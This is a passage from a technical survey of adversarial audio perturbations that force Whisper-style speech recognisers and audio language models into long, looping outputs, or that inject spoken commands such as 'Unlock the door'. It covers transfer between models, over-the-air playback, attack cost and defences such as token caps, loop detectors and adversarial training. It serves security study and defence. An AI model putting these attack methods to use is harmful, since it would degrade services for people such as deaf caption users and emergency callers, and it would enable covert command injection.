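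Decoding settings could matter because the attack has to prevent the model from choosing the end token at every step. MORE builds its targets with greedy decoding, and a perturbation that only just suppresses the end token might fail under beam search or a different language setting. Cheng and colleagues found that their attack on conversational models worked about equally well with random sampling and greedy decoding. On LFM2.5-Audio, 87% and 86% of answers, respectively, reached the token cap. But it is unclear whether they reused perturbations or made new ones for each setting.

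Further training gives little protection against attacks that only reduce accuracy. *TransferBreaker* describes perturbations made on four public models, two of them versions of Whisper, and tested on copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the attack still worked after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. These perturbations were louder than MORE's, at 27 decibels instead of 30 or 35. Nobody appears to have run the same test with a lengthening attack. Fine-tuning could weaken such an attack by changing when the decoder writes the end token. It could also help the attacker, since the two Malay versions of Whisper that Zolkepli tested looped far more than OpenAI's own models.

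Some products combine a public encoder with a private language model, and the encoder's weights alone may be enough to attack them. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder comes from Whisper, with a perturbation trained to make the encoder's output resemble its output for a spoken command such as "Unlock the door". The model then wrote the command for 73% to 93% of recordings, depending on the command. This doesn't show that access to the encoder is enough to make a model write endlessly, because a short fixed text is an easier goal.

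An attacker who can send any audio may not need gradients. Glazer and colleagues made Whisper output "hey" hundreds of times by saying the word ten times. The advantage of a perturbation is that the attacker can hide it in an ordinary recording, including someone else's.

### Transfer to other models

A lengthening attack loses most of its effect on models other than the one it was made for. Cheng and colleagues took perturbations made for each of three conversational models and tested them on the other two. On the original model, 81% to 87% of answers reached the length cap, compared with 7% to 13% on the others. No answer to an unaltered recording reached the cap, so a little of the effect carries over. If failed attempts leave answers at their usual length of about 200 tokens, a 10% success rate raises the average to about 280 tokens, or 1.4 times the usual length.

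Accuracy-only attacks give a wider range of results:

| Perturbation made on | Tested on | Clean audio | Attacked audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | Fine-tuned copies | 16.4% WER | 92.6% WER |
| Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | 2% WER | 9–19% WER |
| HuBERT | Wav2Vec2 | 2% WER | 4–12% WER |
| CTC models | Whisper-small | 4% WER | at most about 5.5% WER |
| Conversational models | One another | 0% at cap | 7–13% at cap |

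The three middle rows come from *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT are CTC models that read the raw waveform, while Whisper works from frequency bands and has an autoregressive decoder. The perturbations in that study covered only three seconds of each recording and raised the WER to at most 36% even on the model they were made for, so a stronger attack might transfer better. Transfer within the Whisper family is partial. For example, PGD perturbations that gave Whisper-tiny a WER of 93% gave Whisper-base only 27%.

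Other kinds of perturbation transfer better. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* changes higher-level features of the speech and then resynthesises the audio. Perturbations made on Whisper-small caused a WER of 53% on Whisper-large and about 40% on two CTC models. *DUAP* (2026) reports that aiming for a particular text works better against closed speech services than maximising errors. MORE also aims for a particular text, but it takes that text from the attacked model's output, so it might not share this advantage.

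Nobody appears to have tested whether audio perturbed by SlothSpeech or MORE to lengthen the transcripts of one Whisper model also works on another size. Results from unperturbed recordings suggest that it often would not, since turbo looped on only 17.2% of those that had made large-v3 loop. An attacker who knows which public model the victim runs can avoid the problem by creating the perturbations on that model.

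### Noise, compression and playback through air

Cheng and colleagues added random noise to their finished recordings. The attack still worked with small amounts of noise but weakened once the noise was about as large as the perturbation. The perturbation is so faint that the hiss of an ordinary microphone could disrupt it. MP3 compression also weakened the attack, probably because it discards the fine detail that the perturbation depends on.

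MORE's perturbations are 20 to 35 times as large and may survive better, but Gao and colleagues did not test them against noise or compression. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that filtering out high frequencies reduced Whisper-small's WER on SlothSpeech audio from 39.5% to 14.9%, compared with 6.5% for clean recordings put through the same filter. These figures measure errors, not token counts, so the effect on transcript length is unknown.

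Playing a perturbation through a loudspeaker adds echoes, room noise and distortion from both devices. Researchers have overcome this for other goals. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, played four-second noises from a laptop, recorded them on a phone and gave the recordings to Qwen2-Audio. The noises were meant to make the model write a command. They never worked unless the researchers had prepared them for playback by distorting them at random during the optimisation:

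| Random changes during optimisation | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Shifts and masked frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Each percentage comes from ten runs of the model with different random choices, possibly on a single recording, so the true success rate could be well below 100%. The noises were also loud, with a peak limit of 0.1, 50 times the limit in MORE's quieter setting. The recorded version stopped working after every change of sample rate the researchers tried.

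In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) tested playback more thoroughly. They trained sounds about a second long, disguised as a phone notification or a car horn, to put a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript or to replace the transcript entirely. During training they simulated echoes using measurements from 271 real spaces. In an office and a flat, they played the sounds from a loudspeaker 10 to 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop. In a car, the loudspeaker was near the driver's seat and the laptop on the passenger seat. Inserting a phrase worked in 91.5% of trials on average, and replacing the transcript worked in 89.5%. With the car moving at 40 to 50 miles an hour, inserting a phrase still worked on Whisper-base in 83% of trials.

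To replace a transcript with a chosen phrase, the sound has to make the decoder write the end token right after that phrase. A sound played through air can therefore make Whisper stop early. No published test appears to have played a sound through air to keep Whisper from stopping.

SlothSpeech and MORE fit each perturbation to a finished recording, sample by sample, so an attacker can't prepare one in advance for live speech. The attacker could play an entire altered recording aloud, for example in a video, but would need a different kind of perturbation to disrupt the transcription of a conversation.

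### What one clip costs to make

Gao and colleagues give formulas for the computation needed to make a MORE perturbation. In simplified form, the total is

κ · Σ [E + D(target)] + Σ [E + G(transcript)]

E is one encoder pass, D is scoring the target text with the decoder, and G is generating a transcript with greedy decoding. The first sum runs over the optimisation steps and the second over the blocks of the doubling stage. The factor κ is between 2 and 3 because computing a gradient takes more work than just running the model.

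For Whisper-large, the encoder and the preparation for cross-attention take about 2,590 billion operations, so a single optimisation step takes the attacker at least 5,180 billion. Lengthening a transcript from 22 to 301 tokens adds only about 520 billion operations to the victim's computation. If the victim transcribes the clip once, the attacker's first step alone takes about ten times as many operations as the attack adds for the victim.

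The published account doesn't give the total number of steps. The table below assumes 100, half of them in the doubling stage. That stage is split into five blocks, and the target doubles from one block to the next until it reaches the limit. The table uses the same hypothetical GPU as the earlier cost estimates.

| Measure | Making one clip | Extra work per transcription | Uses needed to break even |
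|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 580–860 trillion | 0.52 trillion | 1,100–1,700 |
| Time, one recording at a time | 7–10 s | 0.52 s | 14–19 |
| Time, victim uses batches of 32 | 7–10 s | 0.08 s | 80–120 |

The attacker's computation compares better with the victim's when measured in time rather than in operations, because scoring a known text uses the GPU efficiently, while the victim's model has to generate the long transcript one token at a time.

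Measured times also suggest a break-even in the tens of uses. Olivier and Raj needed two minutes for 200 steps on Whisper-medium, so 100 steps would take about one minute. On the machine used for SlothSpeech, 279 extra tokens would take about 3.7 seconds, so the break-even would be about 16 uses. This is only a rough check, because the two times come from different hardware and perhaps different sizes of Whisper.

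The other two attacks also take a lot of computation to produce. SlothSpeech transcribes the recording in each of its 100 iterations, yet it added only 60% to 70% to Whisper's normal processing time. The attack by Cheng and colleagues generates a complete answer in each of up to 200 iterations, although it stops early if an answer reaches the cap.

Reusing the clip spreads the cost of making it, but the attacker may also have to pay for each request. At $0.006 per minute of audio, a ten-second clip costs $0.001 to submit. If the provider rents its GPU for $2 an hour, the extra half-second costs it about $0.0003. The attacker would spend more than the provider on every request, even if the perturbation cost nothing to make. The attacker can spend less only where submitting audio is free, as with voicemail or uploads to a video site, or where somebody else pays the fee. An attacker who wants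 to delay one urgent transcript may not care about the cost.

### One perturbation for every recording

A universal perturbation works on recordings it wasn't trained on, so the attacker needs to train it only once. Several exist for goals other than lengthening transcripts, including Raina and colleagues' muting sound and the perturbations made by Ziv and colleagues. Olivier and Raj trained one on 70 sentences to make Whisper-medium mistake the language for Serbian, which raised the WER by 20 to 40 percentage points across the languages they tested.

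At the speed Ziv and colleagues measured, their 30,000 training steps would take about an hour on one GPU. If a lengthening perturbation took as long to train and added half a second of processing to each recording, the total added time would equal the training time after about 7,000 recordings. A MORE clip would reach that point after far fewer uses, but the attacker could apply this perturbation to different recordings by different people, and to live speech.

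No universal perturbation designed to lengthen speech recognition transcripts appears to exist. The closest thing is a side effect in the work of Liu and colleagues, who neither aimed for long transcripts nor reported transcript length. They trained some of their sounds to push the encoder's output as far as possible from normal, without targeting a particular transcript. On two recognisers that use a language model as their decoder, the average WER reached 151% and 181%, which is possible only if some transcripts are much longer than the correct text. On the Whisper models, it stayed between 100% and 103%, which gives no similar sign of long transcripts.

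Crudely damaging the audio can also cause loops, and it requires no training. But when Ginjala and colleagues blanked out parts of their recordings, Whisper-small produced an average of only 1.7 looped words per recording, whereas MORE adds around 200 tokens on the same model.

A universal lengthening perturbation may be possible, but it is probably harder to train than a muting sound because it has to suppress the end token at a different point in each recording. MORE also builds its target from each recording's own transcript, which can't be done for a universal perturbation. However, the perturbation might only have to get the decoder past the first point where it would normally stop, if the decoder then starts looping.

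### Keeping speech private

The protective use that Gao and colleagues propose for MORE could work for a voice message or a podcast, where the speaker has the finished recording and time to alter it, but it would not protect a live conversation.

Even for finished recordings, the protection is incomplete. MORE's WER on Whisper-large was 54% at 35 decibels, so close to half the words may still be transcribed correctly. The speaker also has to guess which recogniser an eavesdropper will use, and the perturbation has to survive any compression applied to the recording. An eavesdropper who keeps the audio can try again with another model. Making the transcript longer adds little privacy, because it is the wrong words that conceal what was said.

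Live speech is harder to protect. A system by Xie and colleagues records the start of a sentence, uses a language model to predict the next words, and produces three seconds of perturbation in 0.6 seconds on average. It raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate from 2% to 36% when the perturbation began with no delay, but only to between 16% and 21% with a half-second delay, which is closer to what the system needs. It had almost no effect on Whisper-small, and the researchers have not tested it over the air.

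People can use the same methods to hide harmful speech from moderators. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk and warn that attackers could also disrupt clinical dictation, emergency call transcription or captions for deaf people.

### Incidents

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report anyone using a lengthening attack on a working speech service. Both groups experimented on public models, and Gao and colleagues state that they did not try to attack any deployed system. In the closest test on a live service, Shumailov and colleagues attacked Microsoft's translator, which takes text.

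The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none have happened, because the transcript an attack produces can look like an ordinary fault. The television captioning system described in *CAST* flagged about one repeated phrase per hour of audio with no attack under way. An operator who saw a few more loops than usual would have little reason to suspect an attack, especially if the altered recordings sounded normal.

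## Defences: limits, loop detectors and changes to the audio or the model

Loops also occur without an attacker, so operators already have several ways to deal with them. They can clean up the audio, limit the length of the decoder's output, check the finished text or change the model. Nearly all the published tests of these defences used natural loops, text the model invented during silence, or attacks with a different aim, so the results may not hold for a perturbation optimised to lengthen the transcript.

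### Filtering the audio

Wong and Shen tested simple audio defences against a sound trained to mute the smallest English-only Whisper model. They calculated how much of the attack's effect survived each defence:

retained effect = [M(d(a ⊕ x)) − M(d(x))] / [M(a ⊕ x) − M(x)]

a ⊕ x is the attack sound followed by a recording, d is the defence, and M is a measure such as WER. The formula subtracts M(d(x)), so it leaves out any damage the filter does to clean speech, and a filter with a low value can still make transcription worse for ordinary users.

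A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, worked best with a cut-off between 6.5 and 7 kilohertz. Audio with 16,000 samples a second contains frequencies up to 8 kilohertz, so this filter removes only a narrow band at the top. Mu-law compression, which telephone networks use to store each sample in 8 bits, had no effect. But the paper's formulas omit the rounding to 8 bits, and without rounding, decompression exactly reverses compression. If the experiment also omitted rounding, its result is weak evidence about real phone lines.

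The closest evidence for lengthening attacks is still the low-pass test in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which measured the transcription errors SlothSpeech caused but not the length of the transcripts.

An attacker who knows about a filter can account for it by lowering L(d(x + δ)) instead of L(x + δ). With a low-pass filter, each output sample is a weighted sum of input samples, so the gradient is easy to compute. MP3 compression includes rounding, which has no useful gradient, but the attacker can run the real compression and compute the gradient as if it had left the audio unchanged. If the operator varies the filter at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random choices.

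Gu and colleagues list a test of twelve input filters on a system in which a small device passes difficult inputs to a server. Attackers who used these two techniques defeated all twelve filters and made the device pass on at least 99.8% of the attacked inputs. A filter may stop a perturbation if the attacker did not know about the filter, but it does not limit the length of the output.

### Removing silence and noise

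Voice activity detection removes the parts of a recording that contain no speech. Barański and colleagues compared it with other defences on speech to which they had added sounds such as animal noises. These are their results for sounds that didn't overlap the speech:

| Defence | Recordings with loops or known invented phrases | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Skipping long silences near suspicious text | 14.6% | 39.8% |
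| WebRTC speech detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero speech detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and known phrases from the text | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero and deletion together | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The counts are zero partly because the deletion step removes the same loops and phrases that the researchers counted. They also tried removing noise with a neural network, which didn't help.

A speech detector would probably help much less against an attack, because the perturbation overlaps the speech that the detector keeps. Cheng and colleagues confined their perturbations to the speech, and the attack still made most answers reach the cap.

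A detector that rejects audio can drop quiet words spoken by honest users. The television captioning system in *CAST* runs its detector up to four times on audio that it first rejected, with looser settings each time. The system missed 19.1 words per 1,000, compared with 28.8 for the pipeline it replaced. Other parts of the system had also changed, so the detector may not account for all of the improvement. On three public collections, the new system missed fewer words than the old one but inserted 3 to 7 more words per 1,000.

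### A cap that follows the speech

A token cap works the same way whatever the attacker does to the audio, but the usual caps are much too high for short clips. OpenAI's code allows 224 tokens for a two-second command, the same as for 30 seconds of continuous speech.

An operator could instead tie the cap to the length of the speech, but a cap based on an average speaking rate would cut off faster speakers. The programmes in the *CAST* tests average 157 words a minute (569,651 words in 60.46 hours). A sample response in OpenAI's *Create transcription* documentation contains the sentence "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day." The speaker says these 11 words in 3.32 seconds, or 199 words a minute. The sentence is 12 tokens long, including the full stop, but a cap based on 157 words a minute would allow only 9 and end the transcript at "on a hot".

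Suppose the operator allows for 300 words a minute and 1.5 tokens per word, plus 10 tokens for timestamps and very short clips:

cap = 10 + 7.5 × seconds of speech

with 224 as the upper limit. The table shows the largest increases an attacker could then cause in a single decoding pass. The times use the figures derived from SlothSpeech's VCTK measurements, 73 milliseconds plus 13.3 per token.

| Speech | Normal transcript | Cap | Largest increase in tokens | Largest increase in time |
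|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5 tokens | 25 | 5× | 2.9× |
| 10 seconds | 22 tokens | 85 | 3.9× | 3.3× |
| 30 seconds | 100 tokens | 224 | 2.2× | 2.2× |

With a fixed cap of 224 tokens, a two-second command could take 22 times as long as normal to transcribe. If the cap scales with duration, the operator has to count seconds of speech rather than seconds of audio, or an attacker could raise the cap by adding silence.

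The cap would cut off transcripts of legitimate speech that needs more tokens than the formula allows. Some languages need several times as many tokens per word as English, so the operator would have to set the rate for each language. Nobody appears to have tested such a cap on attacked recordings, but its effect on length can be calculated. The cap doesn't make the transcript correct, and as Gu and colleagues point out, a system that reaches its cap avoids a longer delay but returns a truncated result.

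### Limiting the work or trimming the output

Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work that enters a compute-heavy stage, from emission caps, which limit only the results that leave it. For example, an object detector may compare thousands of candidate boxes and report at most 300. That limit reduces the work in later stages but not in the comparison.

In an autoregressive decoder, a token cap limits both the transcript's length and the decoding computation, because each token takes one decoding step. The deletion step that Barański and colleagues tested removes loops from the finished transcript, which gives the user cleaner text, but only after the decoder has generated every repeated word.

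Whisper's test for silence has the same weakness in OpenAI's code. The model's estimate of whether a window contains speech is available after the first decoding step, but the code finishes transcribing the window before using that estimate to decide whether to discard the transcript.

Gu and colleagues also describe limits on the work each user can request. In the device-and-server system, an attacker could get around per-user limits by creating many identities. Adding one shared limit for all unidentified users cut the 99th-percentile response time for honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the server then refused 52.1% of honest unidentified requests, up from 2.8%. A transcription service could limit decoded tokens per account in the same way, but a company whose callers send it attacked recordings would use up its allowance faster.

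### Breaking a loop while it runs

Some Whisper programs can stop the decoder from repeating any phrase of a chosen length. If the chosen length is three tokens and the transcript already contains "and her voice", the program sets the probability of "voice" to zero whenever the last two tokens are "and her".

Whether blocking a repeated phrase ends the transcript depends on what the decoder would write instead. Suppose a looping decoder gives the repeat a probability of 0.95, the end token 0.03 and all other tokens together 0.02. With the repeat blocked, the end token is the most likely and the transcript stops. If a perturbation has lowered the end token to 0.005 while another word has 0.02, the decoder writes that word and continues. Blocking phrases therefore prevents exact repetition but doesn't limit length. It also damages transcripts of speech that does repeat, such as a chorus or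 a string of digits.

OpenAI (2022) states in Whisper's model card that beam search can reduce repetition to some degree. The figures from Barański and colleagues don't support this for speech with added noise, where about 15% of all recordings contained loops with either greedy decoding or a beam search with five candidates. Greedy decoding produced hallucinations in 19.5% of recordings, and 77.8% of those involved loops. Beam search produced hallucinations in more of the recordings (28.2%), but a smaller share of those involved loops (53.8%).

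The software could also check the text as the decoder writes it and stop after, say, six copies of a phrase, though OpenAI's code has no such check. If the decoder wrote a normal 22-token transcript and then looped on "and her voice," at four tokens a copy, the check would stop it at 46 tokens. Transcribing the recording would take 1.9 times as long as normal, instead of 8 times under the 224-token cap. Longer phrases take longer to detect. Six copies of a 22-token sentence, for example, take 132 tokens.

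An attacker can avoid any repetition check by making the decoder output varied text. Olivier and Raj made Whisper output sentences they had chosen, so an attacker could try to make it output a passage of several hundred tokens that never repeats. Gao and colleagues expect such long targets to destabilise the optimisation, and nobody appears to have tried this attack.

### Whisper's compression test and retries

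OpenAI's program checks the text for repetition after it has decoded a window. As Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* explains, it calculates

compression ratio = length of the text / length of the text after zlib compression

The compression program zlib replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks much more than ordinary text. The loop detector divides a transcript's original size by its compressed size and rejects the transcript if the ratio is above 2.4. OpenAI's sample response lists a ratio of 1.24 for ordinary speech. A transcript with 111 copies of "and her voice," has about 1,665 characters and compresses to a few dozen bytes, so its ratio is well above 20.

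When a short text that hardly compresses by itself is repeated, the compression ratio is roughly the number of copies, so a sentence written twice would usually pass and one written three times would usually fail.

The program also rejects text if the average log-probability of its tokens is below −1.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37. This check rarely catches a loop, because the decoder assigns the repeated text a higher probability with each repetition.

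When a text fails either test, the program decodes the same window again at a higher temperature. According to Mintlify, the default temperatures are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Zero means greedy decoding. At a temperature T above zero, the program picks tokens at random, with each probability p replaced by a value proportional to

p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1.0, the decoder uses the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures make the likely tokens even more likely. The table gives the chance that the decoder starts a phrase again in two invented cases. In the weak loop, the repeat has a probability of 0.40, the end token 0.35 and one other token 0.25. In the strong loop, the probabilities are 0.90 for the repeat, 0.06 for the end token and 0.04 for the other token.

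| Temperature | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 62% | over 99.99% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 90% |

The first retry often breaks the weak loop but almost never the strong one. Natural loops may often start out weak, but a perturbation trained to favour repetition could produce strong loops from the start, so retries that break natural loops may not stop MORE. Cheng and colleagues found that random sampling hardly weakened their attack on conversational models, but nobody appears to have tested Whisper's retries against SlothSpeech or MORE.

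The retries help with ordinary audio. When the GDELT Project turned them off to get the same transcript every time, repeated text replaced more than half of a news broadcast, according to its *Experiments with Whisper ASR model parameters*. Whisper's creators, quoted by the project, say that higher temperatures make a loop less likely but also make the text less likely to be correct.

Older versions of the program wrongly cancelled the retry when the model rated a window as probably silent, even if the text had failed the compression test. They could then keep the looping text, because the program ignores the silence estimate when the text passes the log-probability test. OpenAI's *Bugfix* made the silence estimate cancel a retry only when the text has failed the log-probability test.

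A loop can also spread to later windows, because the program gives the decoder the previous window's text as context. The program stops passing on earlier text after it accepts a window decoded at a temperature above 0.5. Mintlify recommends turning off this use of earlier text if repetition is a problem, though this makes the text less consistent between windows.

### When every retry loops

The retries can greatly increase the computation an attack imposes on the operator. If all six decodes loop, the program writes 6 × 224 = 1,344 tokens for one window and returns the last transcript even though it failed. OpenAI's code also runs the encoder again for every retry. An independent R version, described in CRAN's *Package {whisper}*, reuses the encoder's output instead.

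These are the costs for a recording that normally produces 22 tokens, again with the VCTK timings:

| Case | Decodes | Tokens | Time | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 22 | 0.4 s | 1× |
| Loop, retries turned off | 1 | 224 | 3.1 s | 8× |
| Loop, first retry succeeds | 2 | 246 | 3.4 s | 9× |
| All six decodes loop | 6 | 1,344 | 18.3 s | 50× |
| All six loop, cap of 85 tokens | 6 | 510 | 7.2 s | 20× |
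| All six loop, each stopped at 46 tokens | 6 | 276 | 4.1 s | 11× |

Six complete decodes also raise Whisper-large's operation count to 6.9 times the normal amount. One loop of 224 tokens raises it by only about 14%, because the encoder performs most of the operations.

The command-line version does still more work because, at temperatures above zero, it generates five candidate texts at once by default and continues until all five have ended. If each candidate has a 50% chance of looping, at least one loops in 97% of retries, and the whole group then runs to the cap. Six decodes with five candidates each can produce 6,720 tokens, though a graphics processor can handle five candidates in much less than five times the time needed for one.

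The program also tends to favour loops when choosing among the candidates, because it picks the text with the highest average log-probability. OpenAI's sample response has an average of −0.29, while a loop whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.95 has an average of −0.05. The program would choose the loop, which would then fail the compression test and cause another retry, even if one of the other four candidates was correct. This follows from the code, but there appear to be no measurements of how often it happens.

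An operator could avoid the worst case by limiting the total tokens each window can use across all its decodes. A limit of 448 tokens would cover a full loop and one full retry. If the software made only those two decodes, the recording could take at most about 17 times as long as normal to transcribe. However, some natural loops need more retries and would stay in the transcript.

Many services may have neither this protection nor the extra computation it requires. Zolkepli reports that vLLM exposes none of Whisper's thresholds for compression, log-probability or silence. It also has no setting for passing on earlier text. Operators who use vLLM have to add a separate check for loops. Cloudflare's hosted Whisper model offers the compression and silence thresholds, with OpenAI's default values, and a speech detector that is off by default.

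### Loop repair in television captions

*CAST* describes a captioning system that Warner Bros. Discovery began using in late August 2026. To detect loops, the system first decodes each segment greedily with Whisper large-v3, then looks for a phrase of up to 15 words that occurs at least six times in a row. This threshold is high enough that the system does not flag a speaker who says "no no no". For longer runs, it also requires other evidence, such as repeats making up at least 70% of the words.

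When the system finds a loop, it decodes the whole segment again with Whisper's series of temperatures instead of editing the text. If that fails, it tries cutting the segment in two, first near the estimated start of the loop and then moving back from the end one second at a time. It accepts the first cut that leaves both parts free of loops. If only the last second still loops, it keeps the text before that second. If no cut works, it keeps the original transcript.

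In the test on 100 programmes, re-decoding resolved 37 of the 55 flagged segments, and the other 18 went on to the search for a cut. The searches tried 156 cuts, with a median of 7 per segment and a maximum of 29, for one 95-second segment. The developers list this variable amount of computation as a limitation. They had no hand-made labels for loops, so it is unclear how many loops the detector missed.

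The same rule would catch the MORE transcripts that repeat a phrase dozens of times but miss the SlothSpeech transcript that repeats one phrase twice and another four times.

An attack could make the repair itself slow. A ten-second segment has nine possible cuts at one-second intervals. If each cut takes two decodes and all of them loop, the system runs 1 + 6 + 18 = 25 decodes, which would take about 76 seconds at the VCTK timings with a 224-token cap. This is unlikely, because the attacker optimised the perturbation for the whole recording, and cutting the recording changes the model's input. But the system has no stated limit on the total work per segment. The extra time hardly matters while the system flags only 0.61% of segments, as in the test, but it could matter if an attacker supplied many of the recordings.

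### Steering the model away from invented text

Researchers have also changed Whisper's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) did this in the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found the features that best predicted invented text, then weakened those that promoted it and strengthened those that opposed it. For large-v3, the share of recordings without speech that passed Whisper's own filters as speech fell from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

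Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, changed the decoder. They compared its activations on non-speech clips that produced text with those on clips that correctly produced none. From the differences, they extracted a few directions B, then removed the part of each activation h that lies along them:

h′ = h − α · (h · Bᵀ) · B

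If h is (3, 4), B is the single direction (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 4). Applying this to every recording reduced the average rate of invented text from 31.3% to 2.4%. But it also made Whisper reject real speech. On the LibriSpeech recordings used to tune large-v3, the model rejected 9.7% of clips, and WER rose from 4.0% to 11.6%.

A milder version first decodes the recording normally, then decodes it again with the change only if Whisper assigns some probability to there being no speech. This cut invented text to 3.7% on average. On the same LibriSpeech recordings, it rejected 1.9% of the clips and raised WER to 5.3%. The second decode adds computation for every recording that triggers it.

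Neither method was designed to stop loops on real speech, and neither team tested its method against an attack. Attacked speech still sounds like speech to people, and if Whisper gives a low probability of silence, the gentler decoder method never switches on. An attacker who knows the exact change could also include it in the optimisation, as they could with a filter.

### Retraining the model

Developers can retrain Whisper on non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts, so that it learns to output nothing when there is no speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of turbo whose training included such audio. It produced words on 9.3% of clips of non-speech sound, compared with 89.9% for OpenAI's large-v3. But it recovered 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and it returned nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. When it did produce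 text, it had the worst runaway repetition of the five models tested. This kind of training can evidently make a model delete real repetition without stopping its loops.

Zolkepli trains the model to write nothing over noise, and also trains it on recordings of people saying the phrases it tends to invent. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included these recordings, adding them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. The best model wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. These experiments concern natural failures, and a model that handles silence well may still loop on a perturbed recording.

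The direct approach would be adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the correct transcript anyway. In its usual form, the model's weights θ minimise the worst loss that an allowed perturbation can cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of CE(f_θ(x + δ), Y) ], with no sample of δ larger than ε

To defend against long outputs, adversarial training would have to search for perturbations that delay the end token, because an ordinary attack on accuracy usually leaves the transcript's length nearly normal. The developer would also need to include speech with genuine repetition in the training data, or the model might learn to stop whenever a phrase occurs twice.

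No published work appears to have trained a speech recogniser this way, but Gu and colleagues list examples for other models. Training an object detector this way raised its speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. For networks that can stop at an early layer, the training brought the amount of computation under attack back to about normal but lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points.

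The computation would be a serious obstacle for a large recogniser. Optimising one MORE perturbation for Whisper-large over 100 steps takes an estimated 580 to 860 trillion operations, while an ordinary training step on one clip takes about 8 trillion. Making a fresh perturbation for every clip would multiply the computation needed for training by roughly 70 to 110. A developer could use fewer optimisation steps, but the model would then train against weaker attacks than it might face.
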